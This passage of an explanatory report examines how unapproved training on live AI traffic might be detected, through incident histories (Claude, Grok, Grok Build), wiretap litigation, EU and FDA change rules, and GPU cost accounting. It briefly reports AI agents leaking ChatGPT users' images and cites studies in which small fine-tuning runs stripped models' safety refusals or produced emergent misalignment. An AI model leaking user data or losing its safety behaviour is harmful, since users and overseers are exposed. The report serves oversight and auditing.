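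Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers that people were complaining about. The same limits would hinder an employee who wanted to collect conversations for unauthorised training. An operator that loosened them to find bugs faster would also make it easier to collect traffic for another model (route 3).

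The engineers also failed to connect the complaints to a cause. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately suspected the change because it was routine. Anthropic knew about it and could look up when it happened, but lacked a clear way to match the complaints to each of its recent changes.

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working set-ups from broken ones, and that it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and promised better tools for investigating user reports. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic announced on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for each problem.

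### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The following spring, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made on purpose. The API and the underlying servers were not at fault.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It did this to shorten delays and announced the change to users within the product. Many users preferred better answers to faster ones, so Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The problem was the product decision, since the software worked as its engineers intended.

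A change to Claude Code on 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit. Engineers meant to clear old reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change also hid the bug in most sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

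Users had a second clue in their own usage, which they could measure. Some reported separately that their usage limits were running out too fast, and Anthropic believes this happened because clearing the reasoning stopped the server from reusing its stored work on the earlier conversation.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and scores on one of them fell by 3%. It removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the prompt, to have more staff use the same version as customers, and to release risky changes gradually.

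At least one person outside Anthropic, Stella Laurenzo, had measured the decline. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. InfoQ (2026) reports that her findings broadly match the symptoms Anthropic described, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim. Her audit worked because she had records from before the decline, and statistical tests on a model's answers need a similar baseline.

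### Unapproved changes and approved mistakes

The table compares the nine changes. For the Claude bugs, the time live ends at the first fix or rollback, which did not always reach every platform or model at once.

| Change | Approval | What users saw | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, line about Musk and Trump | None | The line itself, in the open prompt | Not stated |
| Grok, political instruction | None | Off-topic replies about South Africa | A few hours |
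| Grok, discarded instructions | Apparently for the update, not for the instructions | Antisemitic posts | 16 hours |
| Claude, routing error | Routine changes with unintended effects | Worse answers for some users | 30 days |
| Claude, corrupted tokens | Approved deployment, faulty configuration | Stray foreign characters, syntax errors | 8 days |
| Claude, token selection | Approved code, hidden fault | Intermittent bad answers | 10–18 days, depending on the model |
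| Claude Code, lower effort | Approved and announced | Less capable answers | 34 days |
| Claude Code, cleared reasoning | Approved code, faulty | Forgetfulness, faster use of limits | 15 days |
| Claude Code, length limit | Approved after testing | Worse coding | 4 days |

How long a change lasted seems to have depended mainly on how obvious its effects were. Grok's worst replies were public and easy to recognise, while most people who got a poor answer from Claude could not tell it from an ordinary mistake. The length limit is a partial exception, because Anthropic was already investigating when it added that instruction.

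Grok's replies did not reveal whether a change had been approved. The edit to its prompt in May and the update in July both produced offensive replies, and only xAI's internal records could show that someone had evaded review in May and released faulty code in July. Such records are useful once someone suspects a change, but they would not have shown Anthropic that an approved load-balancing adjustment was making answers worse.

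### The missing case: training without sign-off

News coverage does not appear to document a case of an endpoint that began training on live traffic without sign-off, though court records or regulators' decisions might. The investigation at Cursor concerns whether confidential data reached SpaceX, and public reports do not establish that any unauthorised training took place.

The closest case that outsiders have documented involves Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, and concerns only data collection. In July 2026, a researcher using the name cereblab intercepted the agent's network traffic. On a 12 GB code repository, the agent exchanged about 192 KB with the model but sent 5.10 GiB to a storage service, according to The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026). The researcher reconstructed the uploaded repository and recovered a file that the agent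 had been told not to open.

SpaceXAI said it had retained data by default during the early beta, except for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and that it had respected users' choice to disable uploads. It switched off default retention on 12 July and promised to delete the data it had kept. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, wrote that he had not seen an official explanation of why the tool uploaded whole directories. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether anyone had accessed the data and how customers could verify the deletion. None of these accounts shows that the company trained a model on the data.

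The researcher could detect the uploads because they started on the user's own computer and were about 27,800 times larger than the traffic to the model. If an operator copied ordinary requests after they reached its servers, the user's computer would send no extra traffic, so the same method would find nothing.

A leak can also reveal that users' data has entered a training set. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, according to Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains on anonymised user data unless people opt out. The training programme was disclosed, but without the leak outsiders would have had no obvious way to learn that those particular images were in the training data.

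The lack of a known case is weak evidence that unapproved training has not happened. Route 3 leaves the endpoint's answers unchanged, so users would see no difference to complain about. Training on the serving GPUs, or training elsewhere and loading the new weights, can change the answers, but users rarely complain when a model improves. If the model got worse, their complaints would look like the ones Anthropic struggled to interpret. The operator's own staff are best placed to discover the training, but the operator may have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose it.

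The lack of public cases is stronger evidence that none occurred if such cases would usually become public. If 20 endpoints had trained on live traffic without sign-off, and each had an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that none became public would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 50% chance each, it would be about one in a million. Nobody knows the real figure, but Anthropic took weeks to find faults in its own service even while users were complaining about them, so the lower figure seems more plausible for training that nobody complains about.

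## Otter.ai, Google and the EU AI Act: why permission and approval matter

No public case shows an endpoint secretly training on its own traffic, but several people have sued companies for allegedly training AI on recorded conversations without permission. These lawsuits concern the use of data, while approval to change a model falls mainly under product regulation, such as the EU's AI Act and the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

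### Otter.ai and the meeting recordings

Otter.ai sells an AI notetaker that joins video meetings and transcribes them. Seven plaintiffs allege that the notetaker recorded meetings without everyone's consent, and that Otter kept the recordings and used them to train its speech-recognition and machine-learning models, according to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper*. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account. He was in a meeting that another participant's notetaker recorded, O'Connell writes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. Otter's privacy policy left account holders to get the other participants' consent, but the plaintiffs argue that few participants would see that policy, according to Mondaq.

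The main claims rest on two wiretap laws. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one participant consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is stricter and prohibits an outsider from intercepting a conversation without every participant's consent. Otter argued that it was not an outsider, because its notetaker was merely the meeting host's recording tool.

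Judge Eumi Lee rejected that argument on 13 August 2026. In an earlier case, *Graham v. Noom*, a court had protected a software provider that acted only as an extension of its customer, but the plaintiffs alleged that Otter also used the recordings for its own models. Otter said its purpose was commercial, not tortious. Lee answered that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive". She allowed the federal claim, the section 631 claim and an Illinois claim about voiceprints to proceed.

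Lee was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the alleged facts were true and ask whether such conduct would break the law. As National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* points out, the ruling does not establish that Otter violated any law. National Law Review's headline, which described the ruling as a holding that Otter is an eavesdropper, goes too far.

Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had improperly accessed participants' computers. She also dismissed the invasion-of-privacy claims of plaintiffs who had described their conversations only as "private" or "sensitive", but allowed the claim of a plaintiff who described a call with a medical professional. The plaintiffs may amend their complaint, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

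It's uncertain whether the federal theory will hold up in later rulings. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, which discusses a similar suit against Granola, another notetaker company, doubts that the crime-or-tort exception would save the claim as the federal appeals court for the region interprets it. O'Connell puts damages under the federal law at $10,000 per violation or $100 per day, whichever is greater, and under CIPA at $5,000 per violation. If 10,000 people had one violation each, they could claim $50 million under CIPA alone.

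### Google's contact centre: could it train, or did it?

Google's Cloud Contact Center AI provides a virtual agent that answers customer calls for other companies. If a call is transferred to an employee, the software allegedly keeps recording and analysing it to help that employee, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon, sued Google under section 631 of CIPA. The court dismissed his first complaint in June 2024 because CIPA exempts telephone companies and their agents.

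In its defence against the next version, Google said that it did not train on the calls unless its business customers agreed, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it did. On 10 February 2025 the court ruled that the claim could proceed anyway. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that it was enough to allege that Google had the "capability" to use the calls to improve its models, whether or not it had done so. The judge inferred the capability from Google's terms of service. Top Class Actions (2025) quotes her as calling it illogical for Google to reserve a right to do something it could not do.

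Courts in California disagree on when a vendor counts as an outsider to a conversation. The extension test requires that the vendor use the conversations for its own purposes, while the capability test requires only that it could. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a ruling that applied the capability test to Invoca, a company that analyses phone calls, although the plaintiffs also alleged actual use. Another federal judge let a suit proceed against ConverseNow, which makes voice assistants for restaurants. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) concludes from the case that permission to use calls for product development, including training, could make a vendor an eavesdropper.

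Google later based its defence on consent, arguing that the companies using its software had told callers about outside service providers, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The plaintiffs replied that Google needed consent of its own and could not derive it from other companies' policies, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

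On 22 October 2026 the court sent to arbitration the claims of three plaintiffs who had agreements with Verizon, Uber and Discover. National Law Review's *Google Arbitration Victory in CIPA Litigation* explains that the court treated lack of consent as an element of the claim, which the plaintiffs must prove. Deciding whether they had consented meant interpreting the companies' privacy policies, which were part of agreements with arbitration clauses. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* that the judge also dismissed the claims over calls to Home Depot. After three years of litigation, the court has made no finding on whether Google trained on any of the calls.

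A vendor's ability to train may make it an outsider under CIPA, but it doesn't prove that anyone was injured, so it isn't always enough to keep a case in federal court. In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs allege that Google gave its Gemini AI access to private messages by turning on Gemini features by default in Gmail and other products. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed, or explained how that access had harmed them. They have since amended the complaint.

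Consent can also settle a case before a court examines the technology. In September 2026, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a suit that accused Meta of collecting voiceprints, because the user had accepted terms that covered the use of voice recordings. He did not decide whether Meta makes voiceprints, according to Biometric Update's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*.

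It is harder to say how far such consent extends. Google argued in October that consent to recording overrides any allegedly improper use afterwards (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Says Consent Bars Claim Calls Illicitly Recorded For AI*). The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* takes the opposite position. She alleges that when she called a Chipotle restaurant, she was told that the call would be recorded, but not that an outside AI company would keep it to improve its models. Bleicher and Landis add that she cites SoundHound's own privacy policy as evidence that the company kept the recording for its own purposes.

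### What evidence would answer each question

Under the capability test, a vendor has to show that it could not have trained on the data, which depends on how it built the system and what it kept. Proof that it never trained helps little. The extension test depends on what happened to the data.

| Question | Evidence for the people suing | Evidence for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Could the vendor train on the conversations? | Terms that reserve the right; stored conversations within reach of training staff or software | Immediate deletion, and signed proof that the software in use has no path to a trainer |
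| Did it train on them? | Dataset lists, access logs or training records that include them | A complete record of copies and training runs, with these conversations absent |
| Did people permit it? | A notice that mentions recording but not training | A dated notice or setting that clearly covers training |

For the second row, a single training record could prove that the vendor used a conversation, but proving that it did not requires a complete account of every copy and every training run. Plaintiffs rarely have any of these records when they file suit, which may be why they rely heavily on privacy policies and terms of service.

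Measurements at the endpoint would do little to prove or disprove the claims against Otter and Google. Those claims do not depend on which model the company trained, so collecting traffic for another model (route 3) would be enough to support them, and the endpoint would look exactly the same. Showing that the serving GPUs did no training would not rule out that someone else used the recordings. If they had done some training, investigators would still have to establish whose conversations went into it.

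Deleting text before any training comes closest to answering both of the first two questions, since nobody can train on text that no longer exists. But a system that trained on the serving GPUs could train on a request while it was still in memory, then discard it. The operator could truthfully say it had stored nothing, so a promise not to retain data does not replace a promise not to train on it.

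### What enterprise contracts promise

Companies that buy AI services can negotiate both promises. OpenAI and Anthropic say that by default they don't train on information from customers with specific enterprise contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (September 2026). The article relays a report by The Information that some large customers still limit which outside models their employees can use and for which tasks, because they fear that their intellectual property will end up in training data.

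The immediate cause was a change in June that allowed Anthropic to retain customer data from its Fable model. Anthropic says it does this only to detect misuse. Both companies also collect metadata about how customers use their products, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises what it collects. Tom's Hardware reports no evidence that either company broke its promise.

The customers' worry is still reasonable, because they can't check whether a vendor trains on the text it stores to detect abuse. Under the capability test, storing the text could matter even if the vendor never trains on it, although a firm contractual ban on training would give the vendor a better argument than Google's terms, which allowed training with permission. Courts haven't settled whether "capability" depends only on what the vendor's machines can do or also on what its contracts allow.

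A promise not to train "our models" on a customer's "content" might not cover ratings, summaries or the small draft models that speed up generation. A customer that wants to rule out all three routes would need a ban on training any model on its requests, the answers or anything derived from them, and a right to inspect the records.

### Orders to delete a model

If a company trains on data it had no right to use, regulators can make it delete the resulting models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to tell other companies to delete images from its facial-recognition system and anything they had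 built with those images.

In January 2024, the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models that breaking their privacy promises could lead to the same penalty. A year later, South Korea's data-protection regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers of Kakao Pay, a payment service, because Kakao Pay had passed on their data without consent.

There is no reliable way to remove only the disputed data from a trained model, so the whole model may have to be destroyed even if that data was a small part of the training set. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that data can't be extracted from a model after training.

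A company that receives such an order has to know which models to delete. In a loop like Cursor's, each checkpoint starts from the previous one, so an order covering every model developed even partly with the disputed data could apply to every later checkpoint. Someone may also have used one model's answers to train another. Without a record of what each model learned from, neither the company nor the regulator could tell when deletion was complete.

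### How the EU AI Act treats systems that keep learning

Users' consent to training doesn't give an operator approval to release the new weights. The AI Act covers such changes in its rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Ordinary coding assistants are generally not high-risk. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, the provider does the assessment itself.

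Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count. The provider must also document how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

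Suppose a provider sells a hiring system that retrains every week on recruiters' decisions. If the provider assessed this process at the start and described the expected changes, new weights within those limits would not need a new assessment. If an engineer secretly added applicants' private messages to the training data, that change would fall outside the plan. But it would be a substantial modification only if it affected the system's compliance or purpose, so a secret update could break the company's rules without requiring a new assessment under Article 43(4). Nobody could tell whether the update was a substantial modification without testing the new weights.

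Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops, a problem specific to systems that learn from live use. For example, a hiring system influences which applicants get interviews, and then learns from the results. If it wrongly ranks a group low, recruiters interview fewer people from that group and the system gets little evidence of its mistake. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible, and mitigate those that remain. Article 12 requires automatic logs that help identify situations in which a substantial modification may occur. For a system that keeps learning, a useful log would have to record each change to the weights.

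These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. With some exceptions, systems on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator may therefore need old records to show when and how much its system changed.

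### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices, except that the regulator reviews the plan. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one, under section 515C of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022.

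In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the intended modifications in the plan, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. The testing part covers the retraining data and method, the performance the new version must reach, and the procedure for releasing it. For instance, a maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on scans from new scanner models and release an update only if it missed no more strokes than the previous version.

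The plan can cover automatic updates, but it has to name specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A general intention to learn from whatever hospitals send would be too vague. If the manufacturer retrained on a different kind of scan or skipped a test, it would no longer be following the plan and might need a new application, even if the device had improved.

Auditors can also check a detector's alarms against such a plan. If they find new weights, they can ask which planned modification the weights belong to and where the test results are. Cursor could use similar plans for its releases, although the FDA's rules do not cover code editors.

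### Why an evaluation covers only the weights tested

Both the EU and the FDA insist on testing because a safety evaluation measures one set of weights with particular instructions and settings. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. They can conclude with 95% confidence that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. They can apply that conclusion to an updated model only if they have some other reason to think the update did not affect refusals.

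Experiments give little reason to assume that further training leaves a model's safety intact. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened it, though less. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A test of coding skill would probably not have revealed this.

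These are older models, and researchers chose some of the data to cause harm. Most small updates probably change behaviour very little, but finding out requires testing, and frequent updates leave little time for that. A two-week outside evaluation of Composer would span about 67 checkpoints at Cursor's reported pace, so most of its results would describe versions that users no longer had.

A practical compromise is to run a short set of tests on every checkpoint and a full evaluation at intervals. The short tests should compare each checkpoint with both the previous one and the last fully evaluated version. If the refusal rate fell by half a percentage point with each update, each drop could be mistaken for noise, but the total drop after 20 updates would be 10 points.

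An evaluation of a model stays valid if the operator only collects traffic to train another model, and it stays largely valid if the operator updates a draft model of the kind Aurora trains. The model trained on the collected traffic needs its own evaluation.

### Does any law require telling training from inference?

The WorkloadTruth paper, which describes a tool for classifying GPU work as training or inference, says that no law requires this classification. That seems right if it means labelling each job on a GPU. The wiretap laws cover conversations, the AI Act's rules on substantial modification cover changes to a system, and neither requires operators to sort their workloads.

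Some laws, however, require developers to count the operations used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer close to either threshold has to separate training from inference, but it can do so from its own project records. Training on live traffic would seldom push a model over either threshold. For example, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/200,000 of the EU threshold.

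The classification matters more as evidence. If a court applied the extension test to a notetaker company, proof that the company had trained on the plaintiffs' recordings could help the court decide whether it was an outsider, and therefore liable. The same proof could show that a vendor had broken an enterprise contract, or give a regulator grounds to order a model's deletion. A GPU classifier could supply part of that proof by showing that certain machines were training at a certain time, but lawyers would still need data records to connect the training to anyone's conversations.

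## How the costs of training and serving are booked

A company that sells access to its models has to separate training from inference in its accounts. The cost of answering customers' requests is a cost of sales, which reduces gross profit. The cost of training a model is usually a research and development (R&D) expense, which is deducted after gross profit. Finance departments therefore have their own reason to ask what the GPUs are used for, and their records are one place to look for training that nobody approved.

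### One GPU-hour, two possible lines

Cost of sales is what a company spends to deliver the things it sold in a given period. This includes the cost of running a GPU to answer a paying customer's request. Training may support sales for months afterwards, or none if the model turns out badly, so the company can't match the training cost to particular sales.

MiniMax is a Chinese developer of language and video models that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The *Financial Information* chapter of its draft listing document puts cloud services that process prompts and deliver answers under cost of sales, and cloud services for training, fine-tuning and experiments under R&D.

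How a computing cost is booked depends on the purpose of the work, whatever the GPU is computing. MiniMax also counts large-scale evaluation as R&D, although running a model on test questions is inference. By the same reasoning, generating answers during reinforcement learning would count as R&D, although it is also inference. A detector that correctly classified every GPU-hour as training or inference would therefore still not reproduce the accounts.

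Training on live traffic makes costs harder to split between cost of sales and R&D. When Cursor's Composer works on a user's code, the same forward passes serve the customer and produce training data. The customer needed those passes anyway, so it seems sensible to book them as cost of sales and only the scoring and weight updates as R&D. Fine-tuning that a customer orders and pays for could also be a cost of sales, because it belongs to a particular contract.

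### What MiniMax and Zhipu report

MiniMax gives a figure for each kind of computing.

| US$ million | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.5 | 30.5 | 53.4 |
| Cloud services for inference, in cost of sales | 4.1 | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| Cloud services for training, in R&D | 47.2 | 140.6 | 142.4 |
| Gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) | −24.7% | 12.2% | 23.3% |

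In the last period, inference made up 93% of the cost of sales, and the training bill was 3.7 times as large as the inference bill. A small error in splitting costs between training and inference would therefore change the gross margin a lot. If 5% of the training bill belonged in cost of sales, the margin would fall from 23.3% to 10.0%, and if 9% did, there would be no gross profit. If 10% of the inference bill had paid for training, the margin would rise to 30.5%.

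These shifts are hypothetical, but MiniMax says it allocates computing dynamically under a "unified training-inference framework", so the same machines may well handle both training and serving. MiniMax's *Accountants’ Report on Historical Financial Information* covers all three periods. Accountants can compare the total with the cloud providers' invoices, but they would need the company's own usage records to check how the cost of shared machines is split between training and serving.

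MiniMax's gross margin has moved sharply since then. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79.0 million and gross profit of $20.1 million, a margin of 25.4%. The company attributed the improvement mainly to more efficient models and systems, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). The margin was 12.1% in the first half of 2025, and subtracting that half's figures from the full year's gives 33.7% for the second half. It then fell to 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to MiniMax's unaudited *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

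MiniMax's latest margin is lower than the change in its revenue mix would suggest. Its platform for developers and enterprises had a margin of 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 4.7% for its apps. By the first half of 2026, the platform's share of revenue had doubled to 63.4%. At the earlier margins, that mix would have produced an overall margin of about 46%. The most likely cause of the gap is price cuts, more demanding requests or more expensive computing. Booking training hours as serving would also lower the margin, and an outsider can't rule that out from the totals.

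Zhipu, another Chinese developer, listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology and now calls itself Z.AI. In 2025 its cost of sales was RMB427.7 million and its R&D expense was RMB3,180.4 million. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives higher computing fees as a reason for the growth of both, but its explanation of the increases doesn't give the amounts. NueFunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post about Zhipu's prospectus, puts computing at 17% of R&D expense in 2022 and 72% in the first half of 2025. If that is right, computing accounted for about RMB1.15 billion of the RMB1.59 billion R&D expense in that half-year.

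Zhipu's accounts also show how much a margin can change for reasons unrelated to training. The company used to earn most of its revenue from models that customers ran on their own hardware, so the customers paid for the GPUs. As sales moved to its own API, the overall gross margin fell from 56.3% in 2024 to 41.0% in 2025 and about 26% in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the API business's margin rose from 3.3% to 18.9% and then 24.6%. The 24.6% figure is from The Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI*.

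The company also switched from mostly leasing equipment in 2024, which it recorded as capital expenditure, to mostly buying computing as a service in 2025. Its capital expenditure fell from RMB462.3 million to RMB74.7 million. Companies spread the cost of equipment over several years but record service fees as an expense as they use the service. A jump in computing fees may therefore reflect only a change in contracts.

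### An invented example

Suppose a company rents 512 GPUs all year at $3 per GPU-hour. They cost 512 × 8,760 × $3, or $13.46 million. The company has revenue of $20 million and no other cost of sales. It books every hour as serving, but 20% of the hours are spent on training.

| | Booked wholly as serving | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20.00 million | $20.00 million |
| Cost of sales | $13.46 million | $10.76 million |
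| Gross profit | $6.54 million | $9.24 million |
| Gross margin | 32.7% | 46.2% |
| R&D expense for these GPUs | none | $2.69 million |

The error in the margin is f × C / R, where f is the share of computing hours booked to the wrong line, C is the computing bill and R is revenue. Here it is 0.2 × 13.46 / 20, or 13.5 percentage points. The misbooking does not change operating profit or cash.

Investors have more reason to worry about the reverse mistake. If all 512 GPUs had been serving customers and the company had booked 20% of their hours as research, it would have reported a margin of 46.2% instead of the true 32.7%.

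Internal prices can also put costs in the wrong place. Suppose the company charges its teams $3 per GPU-hour for training but only $2 for inference, because it lets other work interrupt inference jobs. A research team labels its training jobs as inference. Its 897,000 GPU-hours cost the company $2.69 million, but the company charges the team's budget only $1.79 million. If the finance department adds the remaining $0.90 million to the cost of serving customers, the reported gross margin is 41.7% instead of 46.2%, and the research looks a third cheaper than it was.

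### Who says what a job is

Teams in large organisations usually share GPUs through a scheduler, software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. The scheduler records each job's owner, project, number of GPUs, and start and end times. The finance department multiplies the GPU-hours by an internal rate, then either charges the team's budget or only reports the cost to the team. It also needs a rule for dividing the cost of idle hours among teams, for instance in proportion to use. A job's project or label normally determines whether it counts as cost of sales or R&D.

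Job owners supply those labels themselves. According to the documentation of *WorkloadTruth*, a tool for classifying GPU work, the schedulers run:ai, Slurm and Kubernetes all rely on the owner to declare whether a job is training or inference, and none of them checks. The documentation cites run:ai's own documentation but no comparable source for Slurm or Kubernetes, where the claim is too simple. Both are general-purpose systems, so an organisation that wants separate training and inference categories generally has to create them, for example as queues or labels. Administrators can restrict who may use a queue, but that doesn't verify what a permitted job computes.

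The claim that nobody else checks labels is plausible, because a scheduler must account for how many GPUs a job needs but not whether it runs a backward pass. However, the claim comes from developers of a tool that checks labels, so they have an interest in stressing it. They also warn that their classifier isn't accurate enough to use for billing or penalties.

A label can also be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. When a system like DeltaServe trains in an endpoint's spare capacity (route 1), a scheduler that tracks only the endpoint's job records every hour as serving.

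Even with perfect records, the company would have to choose how to divide the cost of such an hour between serving and training. It could split the cost by the GPU time each used, or argue that it had already paid for the spare capacity, so the training cost nothing extra. If the GPUs are rented at a fixed hourly price, the second view matches the invoice, which is the same with or without the training.

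### What a bill could reveal

GPU-hours per token served is probably the most useful figure to watch. The 512 GPUs in the example provide 12,288 GPU-hours a day. If they serve 20 billion tokens a day, that is 0.61 GPU-hours per million tokens.

Suppose someone starts training on the endpoint's GPUs, and the operator's software automatically adds machines to keep answers fast. If training takes up 20% of the GPU hours, the endpoint needs 640 GPUs to serve the same tokens, and the figure rises by 25% to 0.77. If the number of GPUs is fixed and the training uses only spare capacity, the figure stays at 0.61. The operator couldn't detect this second case from the bill alone, but could still catch it by measuring how many tokens a GPU can serve at full load and checking what the GPUs did in the remaining hours.

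Ordinary changes can easily produce a 25% rise. Longer answers add more GPU time than longer prompts do, a larger model uses more GPU time per token, and machines are underused when traffic is low at night. A fault can also cause such a rise, as the Claude Code bug probably did when it stopped the server from reusing stored computation.

Efficiency gains can hide training just as easily. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company's inference cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. Spread evenly over six months, that is about 24% a month, enough to cancel out a 25% increase within about a month. Some of the saving may have come from cheaper chips, so operators should track GPU-hours for each type of chip as well as cost.

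Revenue is a poor substitute for tokens in this calculation. MiniMax averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only about 1.8 million people paid for its apps. A surge of free users would raise the computing cost per dollar of revenue even if the company did no training.

Storage costs too little to stand out on a bill. If each token takes about four bytes of text and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, all the requests and answers from one month on the 512-GPU endpoint would take up 2.4 terabytes and cost $48 a month to keep. A checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model with its optimiser state would cost about $2 a month, while the GPUs cost $1.12 million a month. An investigator would do better to look for files of the expected size than for a change in the storage bill.

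Traffic between machines is a stronger sign of training in principle, because full fine-tuning across several GPUs exchanges gigabytes at every step. But cloud providers often charge only for data that leaves a data centre or region, so the bill may omit traffic within a cluster. Ordinary serving can also move a lot of data. Z.AI now runs prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, which normally requires sending the KV cache from one group to the other. In the LLaMA 2-13B example, the cache for a single long conversation would be 6.7 GB.

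| Anomaly | Training that could cause it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| More GPU-hours per token | Route 1, if the operator adds machines to compensate | Longer answers, a larger model, low demand, a caching fault |
| More storage | Checkpoints on routes 1 and 2; copied traffic on routes 2 and 3 | Logs, backups, new model versions |
| More traffic between machines | Gradient exchange; on route 2, text going out and weights coming in | Separate prefill and decode machines, a model spread over several machines |
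| Higher R&D computing bill | The training itself on routes 2 and 3 | Approved training, evaluation, a switch from leased equipment to services |

None of these anomalies would justify an accusation, but an operator can follow them up by comparing GPU-hours with the tokens served and the approved training runs. Hours that neither accounts for are worth investigating. The comparison works best on routes 1 and 2 when the training is large and not part of an approved project.

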